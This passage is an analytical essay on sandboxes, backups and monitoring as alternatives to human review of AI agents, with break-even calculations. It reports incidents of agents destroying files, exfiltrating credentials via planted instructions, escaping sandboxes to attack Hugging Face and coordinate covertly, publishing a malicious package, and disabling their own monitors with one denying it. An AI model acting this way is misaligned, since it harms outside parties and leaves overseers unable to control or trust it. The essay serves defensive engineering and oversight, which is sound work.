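The agent may also be a poor choice to carry out the recovery. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked and moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked for the files back, the agent searched for them in that folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to rely on people and systems outside the agent, which seems right.

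A company can measure *u* more quickly than *q* because it can stage a loss whenever it likes. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 59 successful trial restores in a row support a *u* above 95%, and 299 support one above 99%, whereas supporting the original limit on *q* took 150,000 tasks.

Trial restores also reveal backups that don't work. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 tried to restore a Railway database, but the restored volume never connected to anything. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data another way and admitted that the normal method could never have worked.

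A restore test is informative only if it simulates damage an agent might do. Restoring a database after a simulated disk failure doesn't show whether the data could be recovered if an agent's token can also delete the backups. A better test is to copy the whole system, delete everything in the copy that the agent's own credentials can delete, and check what can be restored.

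## How sandboxes change the break-even point

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. If an agent works only on a copy of the customer database, it can delete the whole copy and the company only has to rerun the task. Unlike undo, which repairs harm that has already happened, a sandbox makes harmful actions less likely to affect anything outside it, though the agent may attempt as many of them as before.

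### The parts of a sandbox

A sandbox limits which folders an agent can read or change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, explains why both limits are needed. Without network limits, an agent could send secret files to a stranger, and without file limits, it could get out of the sandbox and onto the network.

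A sandbox can also keep credentials away from the agent. When Claude Code runs in the cloud, the key to the company's code never enters the machine the agent works on, so the agent can't leak it. The agent sends its changes to a proxy, a separate program that checks that they go only to the branch (a separate line of changes) chosen for the task. The proxy then adds the key and sends the changes on.

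The machine an agent runs code on can be disposable. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how Claude runs code in the company's chat product, using a single-session container on Anthropic's servers. Anything the agent breaks in the container disappears when the session ends.

A sandbox could have prevented the PocketOS deletion in several ways. A limit on reading files could have hidden the stray token from the agent, though a limit on writing alone would not have. A network limit could have blocked the deletion request to Railway, unless the agent needed Railway for its normal work. A proxy could have held the token and refused to pass on deletions.

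### The leak rate

Let *ℓ* be the leak rate, the share of harmful actions whose effects get outside the sandbox. If the agent takes an action that would be catastrophic outside in a share *q* of its tasks, the rate of actual catastrophes is *q*·*ℓ*. The company can remove review when:

*p*·*d_f*·*D* + *q*·*ℓ*·*d_c*·*L* < *r*

Suppose the leak rate in the running example is 2% (an illustrative figure). The limit on the agent's own rate of harmful actions is then:

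*q*\* = *r* / (*ℓ*·*d_c*·*L*) = $5 / (0.02 × $250,000) = 1 in 1,000

Without the sandbox, the limit was 1 in 50,000. If the company has both the sandbox and the backups from the undo example, which cut the average loss to $29,750, the limit rises to $5 / (0.02 × 0.5 × $29,750), or about 1.7%. The table shows the effect on the agent with *p* = 10% and *q* = 1 in 100,000.

| Protection | Limit *q*\* | Budget used by catastrophic actions | Budget used in total |
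|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 50,000 | 50% | 130% |
| Undo | 1 in 3,000 | 3% | 83% |
| Sandbox | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 81% |
| Sandbox and undo | 1 in 60 | 0.06% | 80% |

Ordinary failures use 80% of the budget in every row. With both protections in place, making this agent even safer would gain the company almost nothing. The agent could take a harmful action in 1 of 300 tasks before review became worth keeping. But if *p* rose from 10% to 13%, ordinary failures alone would exceed the budget, and the company would need its reviewers back however good the sandbox was. Ordinary failures are now the main limit if the agent commits more than about seven of them for every harmful action, compared with 6,250 at the start.

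So for a company with a good sandbox and good backups, task success may determine when it can remove human review, even if the agent handles valuable systems.

The 1.7% figure holds only if recovery works as well on leaks as on other harmful actions, which is doubtful. Many of the actions that get out of a sandbox will be uploads or messages to strangers, which backups can't undo. The limit is about 1 in 500 if recovery works on only half of the leaks, and 1 in 1,000, the same as with no backups, if it never works on them.

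### What confinement costs

For the same agent working without review, the sandbox cuts the expected catastrophic loss from $5 to 10 cents per task. An uncaught ordinary failure costs $60, so the $4.90 saving disappears if the sandbox makes the agent fail about eight more tasks per hundred.

A sandbox can easily block something essential if the work depends on the network or on live systems. An agent can't install a missing software library without a connection, or find out why the live website is slow by studying a copy that nobody visits. If the agent reports that it couldn't reach a server, the company learns of the problem at once and a reviewer would add little, though someone else has to do the task. It is worse if the agent hides the problem and works around it, perhaps by testing its code on invented data. Suppose the sandbox blocks something essential in 4% of tasks and the agent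 hides the problem each time. Then *p* rises from 10% to 13.6%, and the company has to keep its reviewers to catch bad work.

Sandboxes caused other problems in Anthropic's products. The disposable container limits the damage Claude can do, but it also limits the work Claude can do, because Claude can't reach the user's own files or keep a workspace between sessions. For Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on the user's own computer, Anthropic chose a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the agent's control software outside and kept only the code that the agent runs inside the machine. Customers' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity in the virtual machine. Administrators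 can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Harm can also leave the sandbox in the finished work. For example, an agent might write a database update that works on the test copy but deletes customer records when the company runs it on the live system. Suppose a tenth of the agent's harmful actions are of this kind, and nobody checks the work. All of these get out, along with 2% of the rest, so the overall leak rate is 11.8% and the limit on *q* tightens from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,900.

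The company therefore has to decide again about review, but only for work that leaves the sandbox. It can let the agent do anything inside the sandbox and have a person read the pull request before merging it. If the agent takes a harmful action in 1 of 1,000 tasks, a reviewer who stops half of the harmful actions hidden in finished work prevents $25 of losses per task, well above the $5 the review costs. At 1 in 100,000, the same reviewer prevents only 25 cents of such losses. Catching ordinary failures at *p* = 10% saves another $4, but the total of $4.25 is still less than the review costs.

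### Fewer prompts and permitted routes

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. The agent mostly runs without asking inside the sandbox, and asks for permission to go outside it. At that rate, a task that once raised 100 prompts would raise 16, and the five minutes of attention that $5 buys would allow 19 seconds per prompt instead of three. The remaining prompts are also more likely to matter.

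The 84% figure measures interruptions, though, and doesn't show how often harm gets out of the sandbox. Anthropic describes cases but gives no rates for that. It writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to bring down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It thinks failures have become less likely, but that one failure could now do more damage.

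In February 2026, an Anthropic security researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's checks on the model look for actions the user didn't ask for, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Limits on file or network access would have blocked the theft in every run.

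An outside researcher found a different gap in Claude Cowork. Its network limit allowed connections to Anthropic's servers, which the product needs to work. A file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and Claude would upload the user's other files to that account. The sandbox worked as designed but didn't prevent the leak. Anthropic now accepts only the session's own key on that route.

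The leak rate is thus an average over routes, most of which may be completely closed while a few let everything through, so it depends on which routes the agent tries. Across its products, Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up and that the weak points were in components it had built itself. A company that writes its own proxy should probably assume a higher leak rate for the proxy.

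### When leaks are not independent

The formula *q*·*ℓ* treats each harmful action as a separate draw with the same small chance of getting out of the sandbox. This fails for an agent that keeps trying to get out. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 35 attempts have about a 50% chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts have an 87% chance. The agent may also learn from its failures, which would make later attempts more likely to work.

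A configuration mistake breaks the assumption differently, by letting every harmful action through. An agent that does 50,000 tasks a year and attempts a harmful action in 1 of 1,000 makes 50 such attempts. If each has an independent 2% chance of leaking, the company expects one leak, costing $500,000. If instead there is a 2% chance that the sandbox is open all year and all 50 leak, and otherwise none do, the expected loss is still $500,000. But it now consists of a 2% chance of losing $25 million, which might bankrupt a company that could pay for one leak.

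Both problems appeared in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to block internet access and isolate agents on different tasks from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested the sandbox. OpenAI had left one internal service accessible so that agents could install software packages.

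The agents found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. After one agent found a weakness at Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing to help. The leaks were therefore not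 independent, because one agent's success affected the others' chances.

The agents also put the most pressure on the sandbox where they were failing. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Some had no solution. The break-even equation has separate terms for *p* and *ℓ*, but the two can rise together, because a persistent agent that can't finish its task has more reason to look for a way out of the sandbox.

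OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant these findings were. They rebuilt the service, which erased the message board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

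An ordinary office agent is much less likely to attack infrastructure in this way. OpenAI had asked these models to attack software and had left out safeguards that its public products use. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The incident therefore gives little indication of the size of *ℓ* in a normal company, though it is strong evidence that *ℓ* isn't constant.

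OpenAI has since separated risky work more strictly, so that compromising one service should not be enough to reach the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and evaluation where its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The changes have delayed its research at what it calls significant cost.

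### One open connection, many exposed runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in six of these runs Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had left the connection open, so the models did not need to break out of anything. In one run, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed.

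A company shouldn't use six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, as a leak rate. All six were in tests from the same firm, and four hit the same organisation. The network limit didn't exist in those tests, so the leak rate for those runs was effectively 100%.

The count was also too low, because Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic disclosed it in an assessment published in September, after it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In a letter, the office of US Representative Greg Casar had already objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the earlier incidents.

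In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In its September assessment, after further experiments, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So both *q* and *ℓ* were high in these runs. Anthropic still believes that isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

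Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify that configuration before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. A new classifier blocks escape attempts as they happen. Anthropic's check of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software. It did find that models had used various configuration mistakes, though none of these had led to external harm.

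A second layer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Two layers that each let through 2% of harmful actions would together let through 1 in 2,500 if they failed independently. If half of the harmful actions that pass the first layer also pass the second, the two together still let through 1%. Monitoring may be less independent than it looks. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads the model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning described the environment as simulated.

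An agent may also be able to change the monitor. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes a report from OpenAI about two internal coding jobs in October 2026. One agent switched off alerts meant for the security team after misreading an instruction not to send messages. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI didn't know whether the agents were overzealous or inclined to avoid monitoring. In either case, the monitor should be kept where the agent can't reach it, for the same reason the company's passwords should be.

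### Showing that the sandbox holds

In the running example, a sandbox with a 2% leak rate supplies 1.7 of the 4.7 nines of reliability originally required of the agent, so the agent has to supply only the other three.

This makes testing much faster. By the rule of three, a company needs 3,000 tasks without a harmful action to support a *q* below 1 in 1,000, and 150 harmful actions without a leak to support an *ℓ* below 2%. The agent gets through 3,000 tasks in three weeks, whereas testing the original limit took three years. Testers can stage the 150 harmful actions, so the company doesn't have to wait for them to happen.

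But the staged actions have to resemble what the agent would really do, including any search for a way out of the sandbox. All 150 could also fail to leak from a machine carefully set up for the test, which would prove little about a machine someone else sets up next month, so checking each configuration matters as much as measuring the average leak rate. If the true leak rate is 20% instead of 2%, the limit on *q* is 1 in 10,000, and a company that relied on the 2% figure may have removed review from an agent ten times too dangerous.

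Anthropic recommends that the model under test try to escape its sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model examines the configuration for weaknesses, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the trial ideally takes place inside a second sandbox without internet access. Anthropic advises testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a single brief attempt could miss a rare way out.

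Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, similarly calls for assurance that covers "both the AI itself and the system around it" (as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*), and for protections that stay effective as agents become more capable. A leak rate measured with one model may be too low to use in the break-even calculation for the next, because a more capable model may find a route that the earlier one missed. The company therefore has to retest the sandbox when it changes models, even if the sandbox is the same.
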